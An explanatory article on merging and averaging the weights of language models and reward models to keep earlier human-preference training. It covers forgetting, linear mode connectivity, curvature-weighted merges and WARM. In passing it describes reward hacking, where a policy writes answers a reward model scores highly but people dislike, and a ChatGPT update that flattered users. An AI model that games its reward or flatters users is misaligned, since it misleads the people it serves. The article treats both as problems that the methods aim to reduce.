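# Weight averaging and model merging to retain earlier learned preferences

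## How preferences are learned in stages and how they are lost

Weight averaging, or model merging, combines several neural networks into one by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The networks must have the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the others. Language model developers use it partly to retain what a model learned from earlier human judgments when they train it on newer ones.

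Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Each round of training on one set of comparisons is a *stage*. A model trained only on the new stage tends to lose some of what it learned in the old one, which researchers call forgetting. The usual remedy is to retrain on every comparison ever collected, but this takes a lot of compute and needs data that the developer may no longer have. Averaging the weights of the old and new models takes almost no compute. How much of the earlier learning it preserves depends on how the two models were produced and on what the annotators in the two stages disagreed about.

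### Reward models and policies

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI's researchers set out for their InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Annotators ranked several answers to the same prompt. From these rankings the researchers trained a *reward model*, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it gives a single number, a score, to an answer. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the training loss is

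loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, after a statistical model of paired comparisons. A difference of 0 means that the reward model gives each answer an even chance of being the annotator's choice; a difference of 2 means 88% for the higher-scoring one. The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Nobody expects it to be near 100%. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models matched them about 72% of the time.

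The *policy* is the language model that writes the answers. The developer starts from a model π₀ that has already learned to imitate good answers and trains it to maximise, on average over prompts and its own answers,

r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The second term is the KL penalty. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without such a penalty, policies tend to drift towards answers that score well but read badly. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) point out in *WARM*, a Google DeepMind paper on reward models, that the penalty can also leave the policy undertrained.

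Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same loss to the policy itself. DPO replaces each answer's score with how much more likely the policy is to produce that answer than a reference model is.

### What changes between stages

Developers usually train on human preferences in more than one round. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Anthropic and Meta ran rounds roughly weekly, each time collecting new comparisons from annotators using updated models. The instructions to annotators change as well. During InstructGPT's training, OpenAI told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it told them to do the reverse. Regulations and customs also change, and *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes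 rerunning the whole pipeline after each such change as impractical. One person's judgments can change too. In the experiments of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), models fitted to some participants' early answers became progressively worse at predicting their later ones.

The early annotators of a hypothetical assistant prefer that it decline questions about medicine doses and send the user to a pharmacist. Later annotators, working from new guidelines, prefer a careful answer that gives the dose limits and warnings. Both groups prefer truthful answers to false ones. The early annotators also prefer that the assistant refuse to help people get into a neighbour's wifi, but the later dataset contains only medical questions.

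The old comparisons now fall into three kinds:

- **Old-only** comparisons, such as the wifi requests, on which the new data are silent.
- **Agreed** comparisons, such as a true statement about antibiotics against a false one, on which both stages make the same choice.
- **Contradicted** comparisons, such as the dose questions, on which the new annotators choose the answer that the old ones rejected.

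No single model can satisfy both stages on contradicted comparisons. Suppose both groups of annotators saw the same dose question with the same refusal and the same careful answer, and the old group preferred the refusal while the new group preferred the careful answer. A reward model that scores the refusal higher agrees with the old group and disagrees with the new one, and scoring the careful answer higher does the reverse. On these comparisons, accuracy against the old labels and accuracy against the new labels therefore always add up to 100%, ties aside.

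Pooling old and new preference labels does not resolve a conflict between them. If a share p of the pooled labels favours the refusal, the loss is lowest where σ(score difference) = p. With 700 old labels favouring the refusal and 300 new ones opposing it, the reward model gives the refusal a 70% probability of being preferred, and a policy trained against that model continues to refuse. The larger dataset determines the outcome, even if it is older. Resolving the conflict requires information in the prompt that distinguishes the cases, such as a line stating that the user is a nurse. The InstructGPT paper similarly suggests that what a model refuses should probably be configurable at the time of use.

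Earlier preferences can also weaken when nobody removes them. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped a ChatGPT update that flattered its users. OpenAI's early assessment, in its May post *expanding on sycophancy*, was that several changes, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept the flattery in check. That signal was still part of the training but had less weight.

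### Retention and gain

*Retention* is how well an updated model does on held-out comparisons from the old stage, relative to the old model. *Gain* is its improvement over the old model on held-out comparisons from the new stage. The invented figures below show how an update on the new data alone changes the assistant.

| Held-out comparisons | Number | Old model correct | Updated model correct |
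|---|---|---|---|
| Old stage: old-only | 600 | 450 | 360 |
| Old stage: agreed | 300 | 225 | 231 |
| Old stage: contradicted | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| **Old stage, total** | **1,000** | **750** | **616** |
| New stage: agreed | 400 | 300 | 308 |
| New stage: contradicted | 600 | 150 | 450 |
| **New stage, total** | **1,000** | **450** | **758** |

Accuracy on the old stage falls 13.4 points, from 75.0% to 61.6%, while accuracy on the new stage rises 30.8 points. Five points of the loss come from the dose questions, where the update did what the developer wanted. Nine come from requests like the wifi ones, where nobody asked for a change, and a small gain on the agreed comparisons offsets part of the loss. Only the nine points are harmful forgetting. A merged model that scored the full 75% on the old test set would be suspect, because it would probably still refuse to discuss doses.

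When there are more than two stages, researchers average the change over all the earlier stages and call the result backward transfer. A negative value means forgetting.

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO in two stages to measure how much of an earlier preference is lost. They used four pairs of preference datasets and trained on each pair in both orders. They define accuracy as the share of comparisons on which training widened the gap in favour of the chosen answer, so the untrained model scores 50%. One pair consisted of the harmlessness and helpfulness sets from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public comparisons. When the model was trained on harmlessness first, its harmlessness accuracy fell from 67.0% to 61.4% during the helpfulness stage, while its helpfulness accuracy rose from 38.1% to 57.8%. In the opposite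 order, helpfulness accuracy fell from 66.1% to 55.4%.

The two HH-RLHF sets share under 1% of their prompts, and the researchers found no pair with flipped labels, so nearly all of this loss was on comparisons found only in the earlier set. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) helps explain how this can happen, since it found that reward models trained only on helpfulness did far worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. Refusing is often preferred in the harmlessness data and complying in the helpfulness data, and a model generalises from whichever it is trained on. In the same way, training on comparisons about medicine doses can make an assistant less likely to refuse requests about wifi.

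Some preferences survived later training in Bhandari and colleagues' tests. Accuracy on instruction-following rose from 85.1% to 87.8% after a later stage on honesty, and accuracy on a very strong harmlessness signal from another dataset stayed at about 96% through later helpfulness training. They also measured the angle between the new stage's gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights) and those of the old objective. It was close to 90 degrees in every setting, which points to the weights drifting sideways more than moving directly against the old objective. They call this evidence suggestive, and it comes from one model with light-weight adapters, so differences of a point or two mean little.

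### Four ways to update a model

| Way to update | Data needed | Training per update | Models in memory when in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | New comparisons | One run over the new data | One |
| Joint retraining | Old and new comparisons | One run over everything | One |
| Prediction ensemble | New comparisons, and the old model | One run over the new data | All of them, each run on every answer |
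| Merging | New comparisons, and the old model's weights | One run over the new data, then an average | One |

**Training on the new data only** takes the least compute, but the model forgets earlier preferences. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six preference datasets in a row. At the end, a language model acting as judge gave its answers an average of 39.7 across the six tasks, against 57.0 for a model trained on all six together. Forgetting can be more severe in supervised training, where the model imitates example answers. In one experiment in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), accuracy on an old coding task fell from 100% to 5.43%. Developers compute the KL penalty on the prompts of the current stage, so it leaves drift on earlier prompts unchecked, as *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues from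 tests on vision-language models.

Anthropic used **joint retraining** in 2022, mixing new comparisons with old ones and training a fresh model at every iteration. Meta kept training on its 1.5 million original comparison pairs throughout Llama 2's rounds. Larger models handle conflicting data better. When Anthropic gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in its smallest reward model and by 1.5% in its largest.

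Replaying only part of the old data takes less compute. *COPR* (2023) keeps 1% of it. In the coding experiment just mentioned, replay kept the old task at 97.83% with no loss on the new one. If the old data are no longer available, the model can generate substitutes, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this eliminated forgetting in a toy experiment. Replay is a serious alternative to merging, so a study that compares merging only with training on the new data uses the weakest baseline.

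**A prediction ensemble** keeps the old and new reward models and averages their scores. Ensembles of reward models trained on the same preferences are better guides than single reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports final performance up to about 30% higher when picking the best of many answers, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. But memory and compute grow in proportion to the number of models. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) consider full ensembles infeasible for sufficiently large models and propose one shared network with several small output layers.

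**Merging** averages the weights themselves:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × old weights + λ × new weights

The *merging coefficient* λ is the newer model's share of the average, so λ = 0 gives the old model and λ = 1 the new one. The models being averaged are called *parents*. Ramé and colleagues used an equal average of several reward models to avoid running every model in an ensemble. Because neural networks are not linear, averaging their weights does not generally average their outputs. The method depends on models along the straight line between the parents' weights also performing well, a property called linear mode connectivity.

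Suppose for the moment that the outputs do average. Let m_old and m_new be the margins by which the old and new reward models favour the answer that the old annotators chose. The merged margin is (1 − λ) × m_old + λ × m_new. Where m_old is positive and m_new negative, it crosses zero at

λ* = m_old / (m_old − m_new)

Suppose the dose question has a margin of 2 before the medical training and −1 after it, so the merged model switches from refusing to answering at λ* = 0.67. Suppose also that the medical training accidentally weakened the refusal of the wifi request, taking its margin from 1.5 to −0.3, so that request switches at λ* = 0.83. Any λ between the two gives the careful dose answer and still refuses to help with the wifi. Comparisons with positive margins in both parents survive at every λ. Merging can succeed only where such a range exists. If the accidental change is as large as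 the intended one, each relative to its old margin, no λ separates them.

Finding the window for λ requires held-out comparisons from both stages. So merging needs no old data to build the model, but choosing λ well requires some.

### Parents trained in parallel and in sequence

The parents can be trained in parallel or in sequence. In *parallel* training, both start from the same model, and one is trained on the old data and the other on the new. In *sequential* training, the developer trains the old model further on the new data, then averages the result with the old model. A new parent trained in parallel has not been trained on the old comparisons, so the merged model gets the old preferences only from the old parent, diluted by λ. A new parent trained in sequence starts with the old preferences and loses some of them during the further training.

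Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Merge to Learn*, using supervised examples and no preference training. They added scientific reading to a general assistant built on Llama 2 7B. Their preferred method trained a separate model on the science data, from the same pretrained starting point as the assistant, and took its *task vector*, the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights. They then added a fraction of that vector to the assistant. This resembles the formula above, except that the old weights are not scaled down.

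| Method | General skills | Science | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 49.9 | 27.9 | – |
| Further training on new data | 33.7 | 40.6 | 1,005 |
| Joint retraining | 50.6 | 37.8 | 11,766 |
| Parallel training, then adding the task vector | 47.1 | 38.2 | 479 |

The step counts somewhat overstate merging's advantage because Morrison and colleagues retrained five times to find the best mix of data. By their accounting, a single retraining run would take about 2,600 steps, still more than five times as many as the merge. A plain average of the parallel parents lost far more general skill than the task vector did, as did an average of the assistant with its further-trained version. Mixing some general data into the further training reduced the damage.

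In the study's safety results, the stages of the medicine example are reversed, because the old model answered freely and the new data taught it to refuse. The merged model kept more of the old behaviour than joint retraining or further training did, but it learned less of the new. After all three additions (science, coding and safety), it scored 93.2 out of 100 for answering harmless prompts that look dangerous, against 37.2 for joint retraining and 16.0 for further training. On safety, which includes refusing dangerous prompts, it scored lowest, at 84.0 against 95.0 and 99.8.

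Computing a task vector requires the weights the old model was fine-tuned from, and some published assistants are released without them. Developers updating such a model have to train it further on the new preferences, then average its weights from before and after that training.

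## When theory says two models can be averaged

Merging relies on linear mode connectivity, which means that models on the straight line between the parents' weights also perform well. A "mode" is a setting of the weights at which training settles.

### Performance along the line

For reward models, Ramé and colleagues state the property in *WARM* as a condition on pairwise accuracy. If two reward models began as the same pre-trained language model, then on a given test set and for every λ from 0 to 1,

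accuracy of merged model ≥ (1 − λ) × accuracy of old model + λ × accuracy of new model

This is an observation from experiments, and no theorem guarantees it. The right-hand side is a lower bound on the merged model's accuracy, and it is low when the parents differ. In the invented medicine update, the old model scored 75.0% on the old test set and the updated model 61.6%, so the bound for an equal merge is 68.3%. On the new test set, the parents scored 45.0% and 75.8%, so the bound is 60.4%. A merge that only met these bounds would recover half the lost accuracy on the old test set and give up half the gain on the new one, so merging is attractive only if it does better.

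Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, extended the condition to policies. They trained one policy for each of several rewards, all from a shared start, and averaged the weights in shares λ₁ to λ_N that add up to 1. With θ_i for the weights of policy i, connectivity holds if for every reward R_k and every choice of shares

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_N R_k(θ_N)

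Each reward has its own minimum, so a high total cannot make up for one reward that collapses. This was a working hypothesis, and the experiments with 7-billion-parameter policies were consistent with it.

The *barrier* measures how badly the condition fails. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, defined it for image classifiers:

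barrier = highest error on the line − average error of the two parents

They measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points and treated a barrier below 2 percentage points as no barrier. The formula suits parents of about equal quality, and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) restricts its version to that case. Parents from different preference stages are rarely equal on either stage's test set. The two models in the medicine update err on 25.0% and 38.4% of the old comparisons, so the formula gives a barrier of at least 6.7 points even if every merged model meets its floor. For such parents, the useful barrier is the largest drop below the parents' weighted average accuracy at the same λ.

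### Why an average can fail

Averaging two models can destroy a function that both compute correctly. A small network with two hidden units can illustrate this. Each unit multiplies the input x by its input weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by its output weight. The network then adds the two results. In parent A, both weights of unit 1 are 1 and both weights of unit 2 are −1, so unit 1 handles positive inputs, unit 2 handles negative ones, and the network always returns x.

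Parent B has the same units in the opposite order, so it also returns x. In the equal average of A and B, all four weights are 0, so the network returns 0 for every input. If parent B has a share λ in the average, the merged network returns (1 − 2λ)² × x, so a 10% share shrinks every output to 64% of its correct size.

This freedom to reorder units is called *permutation symmetry*. Reordering the units of a layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged as long as the next layer's weights follow the same order. If a layer has weights W and offsets b, and P is a matrix that reorders its units, the replacements are

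W → PW, b → Pb, W_next → W_next Pᵀ

Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^3498 equivalent orderings of the units in a plain network with three layers of 512 units, and 10^55109 for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Two networks that start from different random weights will almost certainly end up with different orderings.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjecture that the order of the units is the main obstacle, and that networks from ordinary training runs will probably have no barrier between them once their units match. Ainsworth and colleagues wrote algorithms that reorder one network's units to make it resemble the other, and used them to remove the barrier between two separately trained ResNets. *BUMP* (2026) notes that this result needed layer normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times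 wider than usual. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), reordering cut the error barrier between two networks from around 70% to between 3% and 8%.

Problems remain after the units are matched. In an averaged network, the units' responses vary less across inputs with depth, until those in the deeper layers are nearly constant. *REPAIR* (2022) calls this variance collapse. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering of units connects, so connectivity depends on which solutions training tends to find as well as on the architecture.

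Transformers have further symmetries. Inside an attention head, one can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the key weights, so there is a continuous range of equivalent settings. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, accounted for such transformations and found low-barrier lines between separately trained GPT-2 models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, trained transformations of both parents to lower the loss along the line between them. This cut the loss barrier between two separately pre-trained 160-million-parameter models from 6.28 to 0.18, whereas matching by weights alone had reached only 6.04. The barrier stayed much higher for OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model.

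*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) also reports that connectivity may fail in large decoder-only models, which generate text, and that no one has a principled way to certify that a matching is the best one. Aligning models this way takes data and training, which reduces the savings from merging. Developers can avoid alignment by starting both parents from the same pre-trained model.

### What a shared starting point does

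Starting two models from the same random weights does not guarantee that they can be averaged. Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a randomly initialised image classifier and trained them on the same images, in different orders and with different random distortions. Their units started in the same positions, but error along the line between the trained copies' weights still rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest.

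They then trained a single network for a while before copying it. The barrier shrank as they copied later, and it disappeared after 3% of training for a small ResNet and after 20% for ResNet-50 on a much larger image dataset. Later copies also have less time to drift apart, so they repeated the test on two of the smaller networks and gave every pair of copies a full-length run. The results were indistinguishable, so the barrier depended on the network's state when it was copied, not on the number of remaining steps.

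A plausible explanation is that units in a random network have no fixed roles, so small differences in the data can push the same unit towards different roles in two copies of the network. After some shared training the roles are fixed, and both copies refine the same units.

A pre-trained model is far past that point. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained pairs of classifiers on photographs, clip art, quick sketches or chest X-rays, starting from weights pre-trained on ordinary photographs. They found no barrier between two runs that started from the pre-trained weights, but clear barriers between two runs that started from the same random weights.

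The pre-trained pairs also ended up closer together. On clip art, the distance between their weights was 178, compared with 822 for the pairs trained from random weights. Distance is only part of the explanation for the barrier, because on chest X-rays the distances were much more similar, at 200 and 255, yet the barrier between the random-start runs remained. The runs on chest X-rays differed more strikingly in the features they computed. On a scale where 1 means identical features, an early block of layers scored 0.82 between two pre-trained runs and 0.01 between two random-start runs.

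Averaging reward models is more complicated because each needs a new final layer to produce its score. A random final layer can distort the features beneath it early in fine-tuning, which makes connectivity less likely. In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues therefore train that layer alone on top of the frozen language model before training everything.

Starting from the same pre-trained weights still does not guarantee that two models can be averaged. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from the same weights landed in a small set of separate low-loss regions. The researchers tried to match the neurons within each attention head across runs and found them already aligned, so differences in neuron order probably do not explain the separation.

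### Old, new and joint solutions

The experiments described so far compare runs on the same task. When the second stage teaches something different, the old model, the new one and a jointly trained one may all be at different points in weight space. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) compared all three in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*. They trained a small image classifier on one task, then continued training it separately on a second task alone and on both tasks together.

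Loss stayed low on the old task along the line from the old model to the joint one, and on the new task along the line from the new model to the joint one. Loss on the old task rose along the line from the old model to the new one. It had to rise because the new model had forgotten the old task, and the weighted floor allows for that. Merging the old and new models could not have produced the joint solution at any value of λ, because that solution lay off the line between them.

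They explain the geometry through curvature. At the end of the old stage, the old loss is near a minimum, so its slope is close to zero and the first term that matters is the second-order one. If d is the new weights minus the old weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss (the Hessian), then

forgetting ≈ ½ dᵀHd ≤ ½ h_max ‖d‖²

where h_max is the largest curvature in any direction. A long move along a flat direction costs little, and a short move along a steep one can cost a lot. After five tasks, the model that had trained on them one at a time was closer to the first-task model than the joint model was, yet it had forgotten far more. In one test on rotated digits, the researchers computed the 50 steepest directions of the old loss. The move to the new model lay largely within them, while the move to the joint model was almost perpendicular to them.

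Mirzadeh and colleagues needed some old data to reach the joint region. Their training method lowers the loss along the lines to both earlier solutions, using one stored example per class from each past task. After 20 tasks of rotated digits, it averaged 82.3% accuracy, compared with 46.3% for training on new data alone and 89.8% for joint training. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) similarly finds that a model trained with a small store of old examples stays within the low-loss region of the first task.

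### The quadratic analysis

In the appendix to *Rewarded soups*, Rame and colleagues work out when averaging two models is as good as joint training. They assume that each reward falls away from its optimum as a quadratic, which any smooth function does approximately over a short enough distance. In the simplest case the fall is equally steep in every direction:

R_old(θ) = R_old(θ_old) − η_old × ‖θ − θ_old‖²

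Here θ_old is the set of weights that maximises the old reward, and η_old is its curvature. The new reward has the same form, with θ_new and η_new. Suppose each training run reaches its own optimum, and let D be the distance between the two. A merged model with share λ is λD away from the old optimum and (1 − λ)D from the new one, so its shortfalls, meaning how far each reward is below its maximum, are

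old shortfall = η_old × λ² × D²

new shortfall = η_new × (1 − λ)² × D²

The squares make small steps back towards the old model cheap. The percentages below follow directly from the two formulas.

| λ | Old shortfall, as a share of the new model's | New shortfall, as a share of the old model's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

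Moving from λ = 1 to λ = 0.9 removes 19% of the old reward's shortfall and lowers the new reward by 1% of the gap between the old and new models on that reward. The new reward is flat at its optimum while the old reward has a slope there, so a small step toward the old model raises the old reward much more than it lowers the new one. Each reward exceeds the linear floor in the connectivity condition by λ(1 − λ) times its gap, which peaks at a quarter of the gap when λ = 0.5.

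Now suppose the developer wants to maximise (1 − μ) × R_old + μ × R_new, where μ is the importance of the new reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives a single best set of weights, and it lies on the line between the parents at

λ = μη_new / ((1 − μ)η_old + μη_new)

Their Lemma 2 states this result. Under these assumptions, merging does as well as joint retraining on the same objective. If both rewards have the same curvature, the right λ is μ. If the new reward has nine times the curvature of the old one and the two are equally important, the right λ is 0.9. A developer therefore cannot set λ from the importance of each stage alone.

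The earlier calculation of a usable range for λ relies on the same closeness assumption, because it treated the merged model's outputs as the average of its parents' outputs. To check this approximation, Rame and colleagues expand each parent's output around the merged weights. The old parent differs from the merged model by λ × (θ_old − θ_new), and the new parent by −(1 − λ) × (θ_old − θ_new). The first-order effects of these differences cancel exactly when the outputs are averaged with weights (1 − λ) and λ. The remaining error grows with the square of the distance between the parents, so doubling that distance makes the approximation about four times worse. When the parents are close enough for this error to be small, the merged model behaves like an ensemble that averages their predictions.

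### A worked example with two weights

The assumption least likely to hold in a language model is that reward falls off equally steeply in every direction. The following example shows what changes without it. Its numbers are invented, and its arithmetic comes from no published source. The model has two weights, a and b. The old optimum is (0, 0), the new optimum is (1, 1), and the two rewards matter equally. Each reward's shortfall is its curvature in a times the squared distance from its optimum in a, plus the same term for b.

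When all curvatures equal 1, the summed shortfall is 2 at either parent and 1 at the midpoint, where each reward falls short by 0.5. No other pair of weights gives a smaller sum.

Now suppose the old reward has curvature 1 in a and 10 in b, and the new reward has curvature 10 in a and 1 in b. The old reward is then mostly sensitive to changes in b, and the new reward to changes in a.

| Model | Weights (a, b) | Old shortfall | New shortfall | Sum |
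|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | (0, 0) | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| New model | (1, 1) | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Best point on the line | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Joint optimum | (10/11, 1/11) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.82 |

The best merge halves the summed shortfall, while joint retraining cuts it to a sixth. The shortfalls along the line still follow λ² and (1 − λ)², so a merge at λ = 0.1 still removes 19% of one shortfall while incurring 1% of the other. These formulas hold for any pair of quadratic rewards whose optima are the parents. Unequal curvature doesn't make the merges on the line any worse, but it makes better points available off the line.

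In the medicine update, a is like a weight that governs how the assistant answers dose questions, and b is like one that governs whether it refuses the wifi request. New training changed both. The change in a was the purpose of the training, while the change in b raised the new reward by only 1 and lowered the old reward by 10. The joint optimum keeps nearly all of the change in a and almost none of the change in b, but a single λ keeps the same share of both.

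Giving each weight its own λ removes the restriction. For one weight j, the objective is a sum of two quadratics, and setting its derivative to zero gives

λ_j = μη_new,j / ((1 − μ)η_old,j + μη_new,j)

With equal importance, weight a gets 10 / (1 + 10) = 10/11 and weight b gets 1 / (10 + 1) = 1/11. The average with these shares is (10/11, 1/11), exactly the joint optimum. This is called a *curvature-weighted* average because each weight stays close to its value in the parent whose reward is more sensitive to it.

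Rame and colleagues suggest combining their method with an existing merging technique that estimates these curvatures from Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to a change in its weights. They say the main difficulty is computing Fisher information for networks with billions of parameters. Estimating the old stage's curvatures also requires examples like those used in that stage. A developer who expects to lose access to the old comparisons could compute the estimates beforehand and store them as one extra number per weight.

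### The cost of a single λ

The example is a worst case, and Lemma 3 in *Rewarded soups* says by how much a single λ can fall behind in general. It allows a different curvature for each weight. The amount lost is

Δ = Σ p_j × (λ̄ − λ_j)²

where λ_j is the ideal share for weight j, λ̄ is the best single share, and

p_j = ((1 − μ)η_old,j + μη_new,j) × (θ_old,j − θ_new,j)²

The loss is a weighted spread of the ideal shares around the single share. If the parents agree on a weight, it contributes nothing, because its p_j is zero. A weight contributes most when the parents differ on it, the rewards are sensitive to it, and its ideal share is far from the average.

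To turn this into a bound, Rame and colleagues define M as the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any weight. Let G_old be the old reward's gap between the two parents, and G_new the new reward's. Then

Δ ≤ μ²(1 − μ)²(M × G_old − G_new)(M × G_new − G_old) / [ (μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M) × ((1 − μ)G_old + μG_new) ]

When both gaps equal G, this simplifies to

Δ ≤ G × μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)² / (μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M)

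If M = 1, the bound is zero and merging matches joint retraining. For two equally important rewards, the simplified formula gives a maximum loss of 2.8% of the gap at M = 2, 16.7% at M = 10 and 24% at M = 100. The maximum loss never exceeds 25%, however large M is.

The two-weight example meets the bound exactly. With G = 11 and M = 10, the bound on the loss in averaged reward is 1.84. The merge falls short by 2.75 on average and the joint optimum by 0.91, a difference of 1.84. Summed instead of averaged, the shortfalls are 5.5 and 1.82, and the difference is 3.68.

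The 25% ceiling is relative to the gap between the parent models, so if the new stage destroyed much of what the old reward valued, a quarter of that gap may still be a serious loss. Rame and colleagues also expect more antagonistic rewards to have more dissimilar curvatures, which would raise M and weaken the guarantee.

### What the assumptions leave out

A quadratic approximates a reward only near its optimum, and training can move the weights too far for the approximation to hold. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this when they increased training from 5 passes over the data to 20. With the longer training, both the new model and the joint model moved away from the old model in directions that were initially flat. The new model still forgot the old task, while the joint model retained it, because the curvature changed along the way. Curvature measured at the old optimum would not have predicted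 this forgetting.

The same problem can undermine curvature weighting. Elastic weight consolidation, a training method that penalises changes to weights with high estimated curvature, raised average accuracy from 44.4% to 70.7% in Mirzadeh and colleagues' test on 20 tasks of digits with scrambled pixels. On rotated digits it reached only 48.5%, against 46.3% for training on new data alone. The method applies its penalty during training, while a curvature-weighted merge averages models afterwards, but both depend on the same kind of curvature estimate.

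The per-weight formula assumes that changing one weight does not alter the effect of changing another on either reward's curvature term, which means that each reward's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) is diagonal. Rame and colleagues defend this assumption as common practice and cite evidence that Hessians are dominated by their diagonal, particularly late in training. The lemma also holds if both Hessians are diagonal along some other shared set of axes. Otherwise, the best combination requires the full matrices, which have one entry for every pair of weights and are too large to use for a language model.

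The lemmas assume that each parent model has reached the optimum of its own reward. If that were true, training the parents in sequence or in parallel would produce the same models. Real training runs stop before the optimum, and many weights hardly affect the new reward.

Suppose the new reward does not depend on some weight. A new model trained in sequence leaves that weight where the old stage put it, so averaging does not change it. A new model trained in parallel leaves it at its value in the shared starting model, so averaging moves it a fraction λ of the way back to that value. This loses λ² of what the old stage gained by changing the weight, or a quarter at λ = 0.5. Adding a task vector avoids the loss because the vector is zero for any weight that the new training did not move. This fits Morrison and colleagues' result that adding the task vector kept far more general skill than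 a plain average of parallel parents.

Stopping training early can provide some of the same benefit as merging. In the second version of the two-weight example, suppose the developer starts at the old model and trains on the new reward by gradient descent in small steps. The new reward is steep in a, so a moves quickly, and when it has gone 90% of the way to 1, b has gone only 21% of the way. At that point the summed shortfall is about 1.96, close to the joint optimum's 1.82 and far below the 5.5 of the best merge between fully trained parents. Averaging this early-stopped model with the old one brings almost no further improvement. A test of merging in sequence therefore needs a shorter or gentler new stage among its comparisons, since that approach, like merging, needs no old data to build the model.

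The analysis treats every drop in the old reward as harmful, even on comparisons that the new guidelines contradict, where the developer wanted the model to change. The old reward may be highly sensitive to the weights that made the assistant refuse dose questions. Curvature weighting would then keep those weights near their old values and preserve the withdrawn preference as strongly as the refusal of the wifi request. To prevent this, the developer would need the old data and would have to identify and remove the contradicted comparisons before estimating the old curvatures.

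## Experiments on reward models trained on the same preferences

When both parents learn from the same comparisons, there is no old stage to forget, so the experiment tests only how averaging affects reward models whose training differed in small ways. Ramé and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind for WARM (weight averaged reward models). They wanted to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a policy learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly but people do not like. They trace it to two problems. First, as the policy changes during training, it writes answers unlike any in the preference data, which the reward model scores unreliably. Second, the labels are inconsistent because tired annotators fall back on simple cues such as length or politeness.

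### How WARM makes its parents

WARM trains several reward models on one preference dataset, averages their weights equally, and uses the averaged model to train the policy. All the reward models start from the same pre-trained language model so that they stay linearly connected. But averaging nearly identical models brings no benefit, so Ramé and colleagues had to make the models differ while keeping them linearly connected.

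Each run went through the comparisons in its own order, with one of three learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001 and a dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random) of 5% or 10%. The researchers kept these ranges narrow to protect connectivity. They also started different reward models from different copies of the language model, saved at steps 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 of its 12,000 steps of training to imitate good summaries. A copy saved much earlier would have made a far less accurate reward model.

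The parent models all started from the same pre-trained weights and the same scoring layer, which Ramé and colleagues had first trained on its own, a step known as linear probing. In slides about the work, they report that the weight average consistently matched or beat a prediction ensemble except when they skipped linear probing.

They also tried averaging two checkpoints from a single run, which takes less compute than separate runs, but the gain was smaller because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar to one another.

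### Accuracy on unfamiliar summaries

The reward models scored short summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which has about 123,000 posts. Variants of GPT-3 had written the summaries, and Google's PaLM-L chose the better one of each pair after reasoning step by step. According to the slides, the labelling model has 340 billion parameters, the policy 8 billion and the reward models 1 billion.

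For the main test, the researchers collected 92,000 comparisons between summaries by other policies, some only pre-trained, some trained on examples and some trained with RLHF. The summaries therefore differed from the training data much as a policy's answers would as the policy changes.

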